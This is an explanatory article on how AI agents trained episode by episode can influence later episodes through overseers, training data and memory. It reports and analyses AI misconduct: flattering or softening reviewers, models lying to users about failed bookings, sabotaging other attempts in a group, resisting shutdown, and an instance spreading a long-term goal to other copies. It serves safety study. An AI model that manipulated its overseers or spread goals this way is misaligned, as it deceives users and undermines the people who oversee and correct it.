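# Cross-episode influence: how AI agents rewarded one episode at a time can shape the episodes that follow

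## Episodes, rewards and the overseer they share

Cross-episode influence is the effect of an AI agent's actions in one episode on the conditions or rewards of another. An episode is a series of actions that share one reward, such as playing a game of chess or writing a research report that gets a single grade. Developers train many AI systems episode by episode, and people thinking about safety have often assumed that this training gives a system no reason to care what happens after the episode ends. That assumption is easiest to defend when nothing carries over from one episode to the next, but often something does. The same person may grade many episodes in a row, or one episode may leave behind files or training data that the next one uses. An agent could then, at least in principle, give up some reward in one episode and so improve the conditions of later ones.

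### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results. The program is called the agent, and whatever its actions affect is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it has observed. The action changes the environment, the agent receives a new observation, and at some steps it also receives a number called a reward. For a language model, an action can be as small as one token (a word or piece of a word) or as large as a whole command to a search engine.

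Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the return at step t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, which makes γ = 0.95 roughly equivalent to expecting 20 more steps. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the agent myopic.

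Unlike tasks that go on indefinitely, episodic tasks end, and a new episode then begins from a fresh starting state. The agent typically resets its own internal state too. Discounting shrinks a distant reward a little with every step, but the end of an episode removes all later rewards from the return, even if the discount factor γ is 1 up to that point.

The rules of a game can supply the reward, but for much of the work that people want from language models, an overseer has to judge the result. The overseer can be a person, a group or a learned model. In *ReSum*, for instance, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained web-search agents with a language model as the overseer, which compared each final answer with the known correct one and gave a reward of 0 or 1. The learning algorithm then makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

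In the textbook setup, starting states come from a fixed distribution, so nothing an agent does in one episode changes how the next one starts. This is nearly true when the overseer is a judge model with fixed weights and no memory, but not when it is a human reviewer who remembers last week's reports.

### Why a short horizon looked safe

Short episodes are appealing partly because of what an agent might do to secure rewards in the distant future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent trained to maximize the rewards it will receive "from now to the end of times". The best policy for such an agent includes preventing anyone from turning it off, and hiding its intentions until it has enough power to do so. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, optimal policies tend to keep an agent's options open, in particular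 where someone can shut the agent down. It also conjectures that at discount rates near 1 they tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite decision problems, so they don't establish that any real system will behave this way.

Agents with shorter horizons have much less incentive to resist shutdown, deceive their operators or seize power. An agent that cares only about reward in the present episode loses nothing if its operators switch it off afterward. It also has no reason to keep up a long deception, since deception can be viewed as sacrificing reward now for reward later, as it is in *Open Problems with Myopia*. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to AI takeover. He argues that if a takeover would need six months to pay off, a model that wants only reward on its current episode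 has no incentive to support it when the episode is shorter than that. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that myopic agents seem likelier to give up power once they are done with it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. It never builds capabilities that would become useful only after those N steps, so overseers have less to foresee when they interpret its actions. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future also have no immediate consequences for safety. The planning window moves forward with the agent, so the agent always has N more steps to consider, whereas an episode has a fixed end, near which almost nothing ahead still counts toward the reward.

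Short horizons might also make misaligned models easier to catch. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen (January 2026) describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. A model that wants only present reward should accept, even if doing so reveals its misalignment, whereas a model that wants to keep its influence would continue to hide its misalignment. The weakness of these tests is that the model may not believe the offer, since it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did.

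Limiting agents to short horizons makes them less useful, because people want them for long tasks. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method with a deliberately short optimization horizon, whose length can be adjusted to trade safety against performance. It also warns that a short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, because if the setup for a long exploit happens to score well by itself, the agent can reach the exploit without having planned it.

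Some developers are training on longer episodes. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) raised the time limit on a single episode from two hours to just over five over the course of training. Longer episodes are less reassuring. Mallen observes that an agent that gets its reward after constructing one training environment has hardly any time to disempower anyone irreversibly, but an agent that regards its whole deployment as one episode may have plenty.

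### Where an episode ends

The safety argument therefore depends on knowing where the episode ends, but people use the word "episode" in two easily confused senses, which Carlsmith separates. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers pick, reward at its end and call an episode, such as a game for a chess program or a conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimize.

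The incentivized episode is the span of time after a model acts in which consequences can still affect the updates that training makes to the model. Training can penalize the model for neglecting consequences only within that span. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode is at most six months, because no update responds to anything after July 1, but it could be only minutes long.

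Only consequences that have already happened when the model is updated count toward the incentivized episode. If a model acts on Monday, its action earns gold coins on Friday, and the developers update the model on Saturday based on those coins, then the incentivized episode extends at least to Friday. If a supervisor instead predicts on Tuesday how many coins the action will earn by Friday, and updates the model on Wednesday based on that prediction, Carlsmith does not extend the episode to Friday. He grants, however, that a good enough forecaster could use short episodes to train a model that works toward distant results.

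Developers choose the intuitive episode, but the training process determines the incentivized episode, and developers can misidentify it. For example, a language model may learn to predict text one token at a time. In the transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the computation at one token also feeds the predictions of later tokens, and training rewards it for being useful there. The incentivized episode is therefore longer than one token. Developers who treat each prediction as an episode might wrongly conclude that training never encourages the model to think further ahead.

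Mallen offers a definition that is easier to apply, in which an episode is the set of actions that share reward with the current action. One can identify an episode by looking at how the training code assigns reward. The number of transcripts, or separate records of what a model read and wrote, doesn't matter.

*Avalon-M1* is a clear example of an episode with several transcripts. Zarov and colleagues trained a language model to work as a small organization, with a "CEO" agent that hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model, but each has its own transcript, and they coordinate through a message board and shared files. Training adds up the rewards from all the transcripts without discounting and derives a single number from the total. It applies that number to every token the agents produced, without estimating each agent's contribution.

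Because agents in the same episode share a reward, a specialist who reviews a colleague's work gets the same credit as the colleague. During training, the proportion of runs containing such a review rose from 40% to 67%. Under the shared-reward definition, a review is ordinary work within one episode and can be explained without cooperation between episodes, though it could look like one agent's sacrifice for another when transcripts are read one at a time.

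*ReSum* uses "training episode" in a narrower sense than the definition above. Long web searches overflow the amount of text a model can take in at once, so a summary tool periodically condenses the history and the agent starts again from the summary. A search with K summaries has K + 1 segments, and Wu and colleagues call each one a training episode. But the judge scores only the final answer, and training applies the result of that score to every segment. Because the segments share a reward, together they form one episode under the same definition. The agent therefore has good reason to use early segments to collect material that will make a useful summary for later ones, which is one of the method's intended effects.

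A single transcript can also contain more than one episode. Some developers train a model to check its own work for mistakes, or to confess to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Mallen points out that if the check or confession earns a separate reward, it is a separate episode. For example, a coding agent might earn one reward when automatic tests are run on its program, and another later in the same transcript for an honest account of any shortcuts it took. As long as the confession cannot lower the first reward, a model that cares only about its current episode loses nothing by confessing. What the model does while coding determines what there is to confess, so the first episode influences the second within the same transcript.

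The shared-reward definition of an episode becomes unclear when rewards arrive at several points. A reward collected at step 2 doesn't count toward the return of an action at step 5, so each action has its own return and "the reward on the episode" no longer refers to one quantity. This problem disappears when there is a single undiscounted reward at the end, as is common for language models, because every action then has the same return. The episode picked out by shared reward can also differ from the incentivized episode. For example, developers who compare several finished models and keep the best create a pressure that doesn't show up in the rewards for individual actions.

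### Ten reports and one reviewer

Suppose an agent writes ten reports, each an episode with its own reward, and one reviewer grades them all. If the agent works honestly, every report scores 7, for a total of 70. It could instead spend part of the first report on making the reviewer lenient, perhaps through flattery or an argument that strict grading is unfair. That report is worse and scores 6, but the reviewer then gives each of the other nine a 9, for a total of 87.

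| | First report | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work throughout | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| First report softens the reviewer | 6 | 9 | 87 |

In the first episode, an honest report earns 7 points and a softened one earns 6. Suppose the developers sample one honest and one softened version of that report and train on the comparison, using the rule in *ReSum*, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average is 6.5 and the deviation is 0.5, so the honest version gets +1 and the softened one gets −1, and training makes softening less likely. The extra 18 points come in the other nine episodes, where they are credited to what the agent did in those episodes.

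If credit carries over from one report to the next, the result reverses. Softening a report loses the agent 1 point immediately but gains it 2 points in each of nine later reports. This is worthwhile if the agent values each report at more than about a third as much as the one before it, so even an agent that heavily discounts the future would soften. The complete separation between episodes favors honesty in this example, so much depends on whether that separation is real.

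Who or what, then, would ever choose the 6? There are several candidates:

- An agent whose ten reports in fact share one reward would choose it as an ordinary investment, because its developers have drawn the episode too small.
- A slower selection process that compares whole models by their ten-report totals would keep the model that scores 87, though no update within an episode ever favored the 6.
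- A model with a beyond-episode goal, one that concerns what happens after the incentivized episode ends, might accept a lower grade now for the sake of that goal.
- A model that wants only its own episode's reward, and doesn't know which of the ten reports it is writing, might choose it through superrationality, which means cooperating because agents who reason alike will probably choose alike.
- A model might expect a later episode, or someone acting after the fact, to go back and raise the first grade.
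- It could also be that nobody chooses it in any meaningful sense, and a habit of flattery from earlier training softens the reviewer by accident.

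## What later episodes inherit from earlier ones

In the ten-report example, the reviewer's memory connected the episodes. An earlier episode can affect a later one in three ways. It can change the overseer, as the softened report did. It can leave text or ratings that developers use to train later models. It can also change the environment of later episodes, including the files and users an agent encounters there.

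Researchers documented all three routes in 2025 and 2026, mostly in cases where no system was trying to influence a later episode. Intent matters for safety because a system that is trying to influence later episodes may find another way when developers block the first. It also matters whether the episode that caused the influence received any reward for it. If it received none, training did not directly reinforce the influence.

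### Auto-induced distributional shift

Machine learning theory often assumes that a program's examples keep coming from the same source, whatever the program does. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named one way this assumption fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a news service causes such a shift when its inflammatory stories drive away moderate readers. The inputs to a crash predictor trained on summer data also shift when the roads become snowy, but the predictor's behavior didn't cause that change.

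Designers may want such a shift. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works well, drivers brake in time and the crashes it predicted don't happen, so its warnings change the data it later receives. That change serves the system's purpose of reducing collisions. The news service, however, was meant to predict what its existing readers would click, and replacing them with more predictable readers doesn't serve that purpose, even though it raises the accuracy score.

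A recommender can change its inputs by changing who uses it (covariate shift) or what a given user likes (concept shift). Similarly, an agent with several reviewers could gain by making a strict reviewer quit or become lenient.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish several things that people often conflate when they say a system "has an incentive" to do something. An incentive for a behavior is present exactly when the behavior would improve measured performance. A recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than the rest, but not if its developers score it on a fixed archive of old clicks, which its recommendations can't change.

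An incentive can be present but hidden from the learner. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the incentivized behavior more often than chance. A recommender that learns only from the current click gets no credit for driving readers away, so its incentive to do so stays hidden. Adding an outer loop, a slower process that compares whole recommenders and copies the most accurate, can reveal the incentive without changing the performance measure. Krueger and colleagues observed this in small test problems and in a simulated news service.

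Even when an incentive is revealed, the learner may not act on it, in which case the incentive is eschewed rather than pursued. Learning which stories drive which readers away may be too hard, or changing readers' tastes may be an easier way to gain accuracy. An eschewed incentive looks much like a hidden one from the outside, and a more capable learner might start to pursue it.

An effect can also occur without an incentive. A recommender may show someone a well-argued article that changes their politics, even if nothing in its training favors changing anyone's mind. So evidence that one episode changed another doesn't by itself show that anything encouraged the change. Hiding the incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent such changes or give the system a reason to keep preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable, since people should remain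 free to respond to good arguments.

### Overseers who remember

Earlier work can affect how a human overseer judges later work. An overseer who has found no mistakes in twenty reports, or who is tired of reading reports, may check the next one less carefully. A run of padded reports can make padding seem normal. The overseer's opinions may also change, so that the same report would get a different grade in March than in January.

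As users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gained experience, they gradually moved from approving each action toward letting it act without asking. Anthropic's study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this gradual change as a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been getting around to changing a setting they disliked. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they changed how they supervised it rather than giving up supervision.

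Newer usage data may be harder to interpret because new sessions on several plans have started in an automatic mode since August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A session without step-by-step approval therefore no longer implies that the user chose to trust the agent. The trust in the original study appears to be a side effect of ordinary work. Nothing in the study indicates that Claude Code tried to earn it, or that an early session received any reward for the freedom later sessions had.

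Flattery changes people more directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured the effect of sycophantic replies, which take the user's side, in live conversations. On the study's rating scales, sycophancy raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 1.06 points, their rating of the response by 0.38, their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51, and their trust in the model's performance and morals by about 0.3 each. It lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 0.51. The study tested the first half of the ten-report story, in which one interaction changes the person who will judge the next, but not the second half, in which that person grades later work more leniently.

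An overseer can also be a reward model, a program that developers train to predict human ratings and then use to score other models. If the people who rated earlier answers preferred a confident tone, the reward model learns this preference and rewards confidence in every later episode. Each time developers retrain the reward model on new ratings, the agent's recent behavior can again affect what it rewards.

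Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained or updated "feedback tampering". In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. Changing the reward function is an instrumental goal, meaning a means of obtaining reward, only if the agent can cause the change and the change raises the reward it observes. If developers retrain the reward model only after an episode ends and leave that episode's reward unchanged, the second condition fails for an agent rewarded only for that episode.

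Models readily learn to influence their raters when the reward comes back in time. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest model's conversations and trained it on them. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement. In the therapy setting, even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

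Training directly favored this influence. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began steering users away from making them. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and each rating rewarded the conversation it was given for, so the experiment demonstrates manipulation within an episode. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly. Models trained this way could still bring the habit to settings where the same user returns, and there it might make later ratings more lenient even though that effect was never rewarded.

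### Outputs and ratings that enter later training

An episode can affect later ones through training data. Each episode can leave a record, such as a conversation, a solved task or a user's rating, and developers select some of these records to train on. The resulting model produces new records, from which they may select again. A quirk in the first batch can grow over repeated rounds even if developers are selecting for something else each time.

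On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

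The rated conversations thus helped set the standard for later ones, but the reward did not depend on that influence. OpenAI had also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This helped persuade the company to launch it even though some expert testers felt its behavior was "slightly off". User approval therefore affected both the reward and the choice of which model to release. Since the update combined several changes, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

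OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The reward meant to encourage that personality favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

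Mentions of goblins then spread in two ways. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, because a habit learned under one prompt can carry over to others in the same model. OpenAI also found many creature words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Such data can include text from earlier models, and the new model then learns their habits by imitation. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than its predecessor. OpenAI responded by removing the reward and filtering the training data, but it doesn't report how much each had contributed to the habit.

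This did not require any model to have the goal of mentioning goblins more often. Individual answers earned reward for sounding playful, not for what a later model would learn from them. A filter for the word "goblin" was at least possible because the habit was visible in the text.

Inheritance can be harder to see when the data from earlier episodes looks harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained themselves by inventing coding tasks and solving them. The models' safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually over 200 steps of training, even though the data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. This result alone doesn't show that the data carried some specific trait, because training on any narrow task might have weakened the models' earlier safety training.

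Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could pass on a preference through data that seemed unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard procedure, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names the owl more often than it did before the training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect doesn't appear when teacher and student come from different base models.

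*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. If teacher and student share a base model, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. To sketch the reason, let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the base model's, and let J be the matrix describing how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is proportional to ‖Jd‖², which is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher.

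The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether it will develop a preference for owls. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the experiments the teacher is the base model with a different prompt. Egan and colleagues produced the effect with seven new kinds of task and regard it as general, but other work from 2026 found it fragile.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace subliminal learning largely to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" sets its size. Before training, 8.9% of their model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, 50.4% did at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.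 The rank 32 figure also fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instruction that had been present during training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only under low-rank training. It attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activity that imitates the teacher's bias.

Misaligned behavior can pass this way too, not just animal preferences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied its transfer through benign data, using both ordinary fine-tuning and methods that give the student more information about the teacher's predictions. It found that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determines its size. Successive versions of a deployed model may share the required starting point if a company keeps fine-tuning one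 base model on the model's own outputs, but this is less likely if the company trains a new base model from scratch. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* leaves open whether a trait survives several rounds of copying. In these experiments, the researchers chose the trait and did the training, and the teacher received no reward for the student resembling it.

### Memory, files and returning users

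The environment route requires no change to the model's weights. An agent writes a note, saves a program or stores a summary of what happened, and this record outlasts the episode. When a later task resembles the earlier one, the system retrieves the record and adds it to the text the model reads, where it influences what the model does. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) observes that, through such a memory, one interaction can affect behavior long after its original context has disappeared.

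Shao and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. The drop in refusals looks incidental, since the strategies came from routine programming.

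Their simulated customer-service agent is closer to the ten reports. Over 100 rounds, it stored its actions and the ratings they received. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. The first refund earned only its own rating and wasn't meant to influence later rounds. But the agent's memory functioned as a learning algorithm by giving later sessions a record of which behavior had been rated highly. An agent with fixed weights can therefore learn across episodes from feedback that its developers never used for training.

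Agents also inherit tools. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task that might lead them to write a reusable program, and then a similar task with a security risk. The second task went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. In 24% to 48% of these failures, depending on the model, the program from the first task was vulnerable. In the rest, the program was sound but the agent used it carelessly. Only the failures involving vulnerable programs clearly show a mistake in one episode harming a later one.

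A longer history brings new kinds of request as well as more memories, which makes the effect of memory hard to isolate. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, when they ran an email agent on a mailbox from the period before the energy company Enron collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore built memories from the first 200, 400, 600 and more interactions, froze them, and tested each with the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without the memory and they could trace the unsafe content to that memory.

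Violations generally rose as memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, memory systems that searched widely through the past had violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favored recent material usually stayed between 10% and 20%. The test deliberately used requests that had each caused a failure in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed assistants fail. Randomizing the order of past interactions left the trend mostly intact, which suggests the accumulated content was the main cause.

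Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran another test on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents can use a person's files and command line and keep their memory in plain text files. An agent might write itself a note on how to run a health check, then follow that note in a later session and expose passwords. This happened more often as the agent's memory held more unrelated routine material, up to 20,000 tokens, in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. No agent flagged the problem. The researchers supplied the routine material themselves, so the test shows that a full memory can make an agent less cautious, but not how a particular agent's real history would affect it.

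These tests involved no attacker, and the session that wrote the note received no reward. Agents can also pick up bad memories from outside. *MemEvoBench* (2026) mixes misleading memories with harmless ones over several rounds of interaction, using planted memories, unreliable tool outputs and biased feedback. It reports that agents became substantially less safe.

Users are part of the environment. If flattered people are more likely to return, as participants in the sycophancy study said they were, then people who respond well to flattery will account for a growing share of later conversations and ratings. This shift in users can change the training data and then the overseer. However, the study measured intentions to return and didn't follow actual users.

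### How a goal could spread between instances

In the cases so far, a habit, a preference or a piece of information passed from one episode to another. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen argues that a goal could spread in the same way. He considers models whose goals are mostly short-term, such as getting reward on the current episode. A company may have many instances, or running copies, of such a model working at once, and at first they share no purpose.

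First, one instance has to acquire an ambitious, long-term goal. This could happen by chance, and in a large deployment it might need to happen only once. A very ambitious task could also prompt it, or the instance might cover up a small failure and then have more and more to hide. An instance that wants reward might also realize that it won't get any, because its developers don't train on deployed work. It might then reflect on what else to pursue, with unpredictable results.

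The second step is for the goal to reach other instances. It could spread through memory files, chat channels, a codebase or context that the instances may share, and if developers train the model on its deployed work, it could also enter the weights. Mallen thinks long-term goals would tend to win out over short-term ones in this setting. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more instances working toward it, so an instance with such a goal has a reason to recruit others. An instance that wants only its current reward has much less reason to protect its goal or pass it on.

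This influence would be deliberate, unlike the refund or the goblins. The first instance would want the goal to spread, whether or not it got any reward as a result, so rewarding each episode separately would give it no reason to stop.

Mallen calls his analysis speculative. His real-world example is the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often referred to itself as "Mecha-Hitler" on X, which he describes as a chance character trait that spread from one output to another. This is evidence that a persona can spread, but it doesn't show that a plan can. The memory experiments give similarly limited support for the second step. They show that notes from one session can change what later sessions do, but none of those notes was an attempt to recruit anyone. Mallen suggests testing the idea by letting a red team, people who play the part of a misaligned AI, control a small and perhaps random fraction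 of an AI's actions. The team would then try to cause a safety failure elsewhere in the system, for instance by passing its goal to instances it doesn't control.

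## How training can select for influence on later episodes

Most of the influence described so far was an unrewarded side effect. Training can also favor such influence, so that an agent comes to give up something in one episode and gain it back in a later one. Whether this happens depends on how the training method assigns credit, meaning which actions it makes more likely when a reward arrives, and on how developers choose among the trained models.

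### Credit stops where the episode ends

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. After an episode, the basic version of such a method changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α Σₜ Gₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave, in situation sₜ, to the action it took at step t. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The step size α is a small number, and Gₜ is the return from step t. The higher the return that follows an action, the more the update raises that action's probability.

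Now take two consecutive episodes, k and k + 1, with a single reward at the end of each, Rₖ and Rₖ₊₁. Let gₖ be the sum of the gradient terms for all the actions in episode k. Training on the two episodes separately changes the parameters by

α (Rₖ gₖ + Rₖ₊₁ gₖ₊₁)

If the developers treated both as one long episode, the return of each action in episode k would include the later reward as well. The change would then be

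α [(Rₖ + Rₖ₊₁) gₖ + Rₖ₊₁ gₖ₊₁]

The two expressions differ by α Rₖ₊₁ gₖ. This term links what the agent did in episode k to the reward in episode k + 1, and episode-by-episode training leaves it out. An action in episode k could double the next reward without receiving any credit.

Flattery could still gain credit by accident. In the ten-report example, the reviewer has become lenient by the second report, so the agent might flatter again there and get a good grade, and that single sample could reinforce the flattery. But an honest version of the same report would score even higher with the same reviewer, so this accidental credit cancels out over many samples.

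Many current methods score each attempt against the average of a group, as in the rule from *ReSum* that was applied to the first report. The group usually consists of separate attempts at the same task, which can't affect one another. If they can, helping the others lowers the helper's own score. Suppose all ten reports form one group with one reviewer. If the agent works honestly, every report gets a 7, which is also the average, so every report scores 0 relative to the group. If the agent softens the reviewer in the first report, the average rises to 8.7 and the first report, with its 6, falls 2.7 points below it. The sacrifice itself cost only 1 point. In general, if helping costs c points and raises the rewards of m other members of a group of N by b points each, the helper's score relative to the average changes by

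−c + (c − mb)/N

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen points out that, by the same arithmetic, training would select for sabotage if one attempt found a way to lower the rewards of the others in its group. Some methods compare rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average, and he suggests that training with these might even favor sabotage between attempts at tasks that are similar but not the same.

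The update rule therefore doesn't reward an agent for improving its results in later episodes, and sometimes penalizes it for doing so. But developers also compare models and keep the better ones, and these comparisons can give a model credit for those later improvements.

### Copying the best learners

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive. Their learners were tiny by today's standards, some with only one parameter, but the experiments are still the most direct evidence of this effect.

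Most of their experiments used population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, as the outer loop. It trains many learners in parallel, and each one updates itself in the ordinary way (the inner loop). After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the outer loop compares the learners' performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both parameters and hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop then varies the hyperparameters at random to keep introducing new values.

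Population-based training copies learned behavior directly, many times in a single run, whereas most other methods for tuning training adjust only the hyperparameters and so affect a learner's behavior indirectly. If one learner happens to have a habit that improves its later scores, its copies will have the habit too, even if the inner loop would never have taught it.

Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" to distinguish hidden incentives from those a learner is too weak to exploit. The tests are so simple that any learner should exploit an incentive once training reveals it. In each test, a learner can do well in the intended way or do better by changing its own future inputs. It passes if it sticks to the intended way.

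### A guess that makes the next one easier

In the prediction test, the learner receives no inputs. At every step it guesses two numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both targets are random with a mean of 0, so guessing 0 for each minimizes the expected loss on that step. The second target always has a variance of 1. The first usually has a variance of σ², but if the learner's previous guess for the second target was above 0.5, the first target's variance is 0 and a guess of 0 is exactly right.

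A learner can therefore accept a larger error on the second target now to make the first target easier to predict at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second target, rather than 0, raises the expected squared error on that target from 1 to about 1.25. At the next step, the expected squared error on the first target falls from σ² to 0. A learner that always does this has a total expected error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 1 + σ² for one that always guesses 0 for the second target, so its total is lower whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

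Gradient descent on the current error can't lead to this trade, because the current error doesn't depend on the next step's variance. Its average update always moves the second guess toward 0. Learners trained this way almost never failed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tuned the learning rate and evaluated each learner by its error on the last step of the interval. In large populations, learners often failed, even though the measure of performance was the same.

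### A game against one's past self

The other unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, whatever the previous move was, but it reduces the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, one that always defects averages −1/2, and one that alternates averages −1/4. Each step has its own reward and the discount rate is 0, so each step is a separate episode. Cooperating therefore gives up reward in one episode to increase it in the next, like softening the reviewer in the first report.

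The learner can't observe its previous move, and its only parameter sets the probability q that it defects. If the previous move is held fixed, increasing q raises the expected reward at the current step by half the increase. But the long-run average reward is −q/2, so it falls by the same amount. The inner loop responds only to the current reward, so it pushes the learner toward defection, while an outer loop that compares long-run rewards pushes it toward cooperation.

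With the inner loop alone, learners almost always ended up defecting, as intended. With population-based training, they often cooperated more than they defected, which counted as failing the test. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that the effect required a large enough population and short intervals between outer-loop steps. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals let the outer loop act more often and leave the inner loop less time to turn the copies back into defectors. Context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment, greatly reduced the effect in both unit tests.

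Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop optimized reward over no longer a period than the inner loop did. A longer period therefore can't be the only reason the outer loop favors cooperation. Krueger and colleagues attribute the single-step result to a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tends to start from the better state and earn more.

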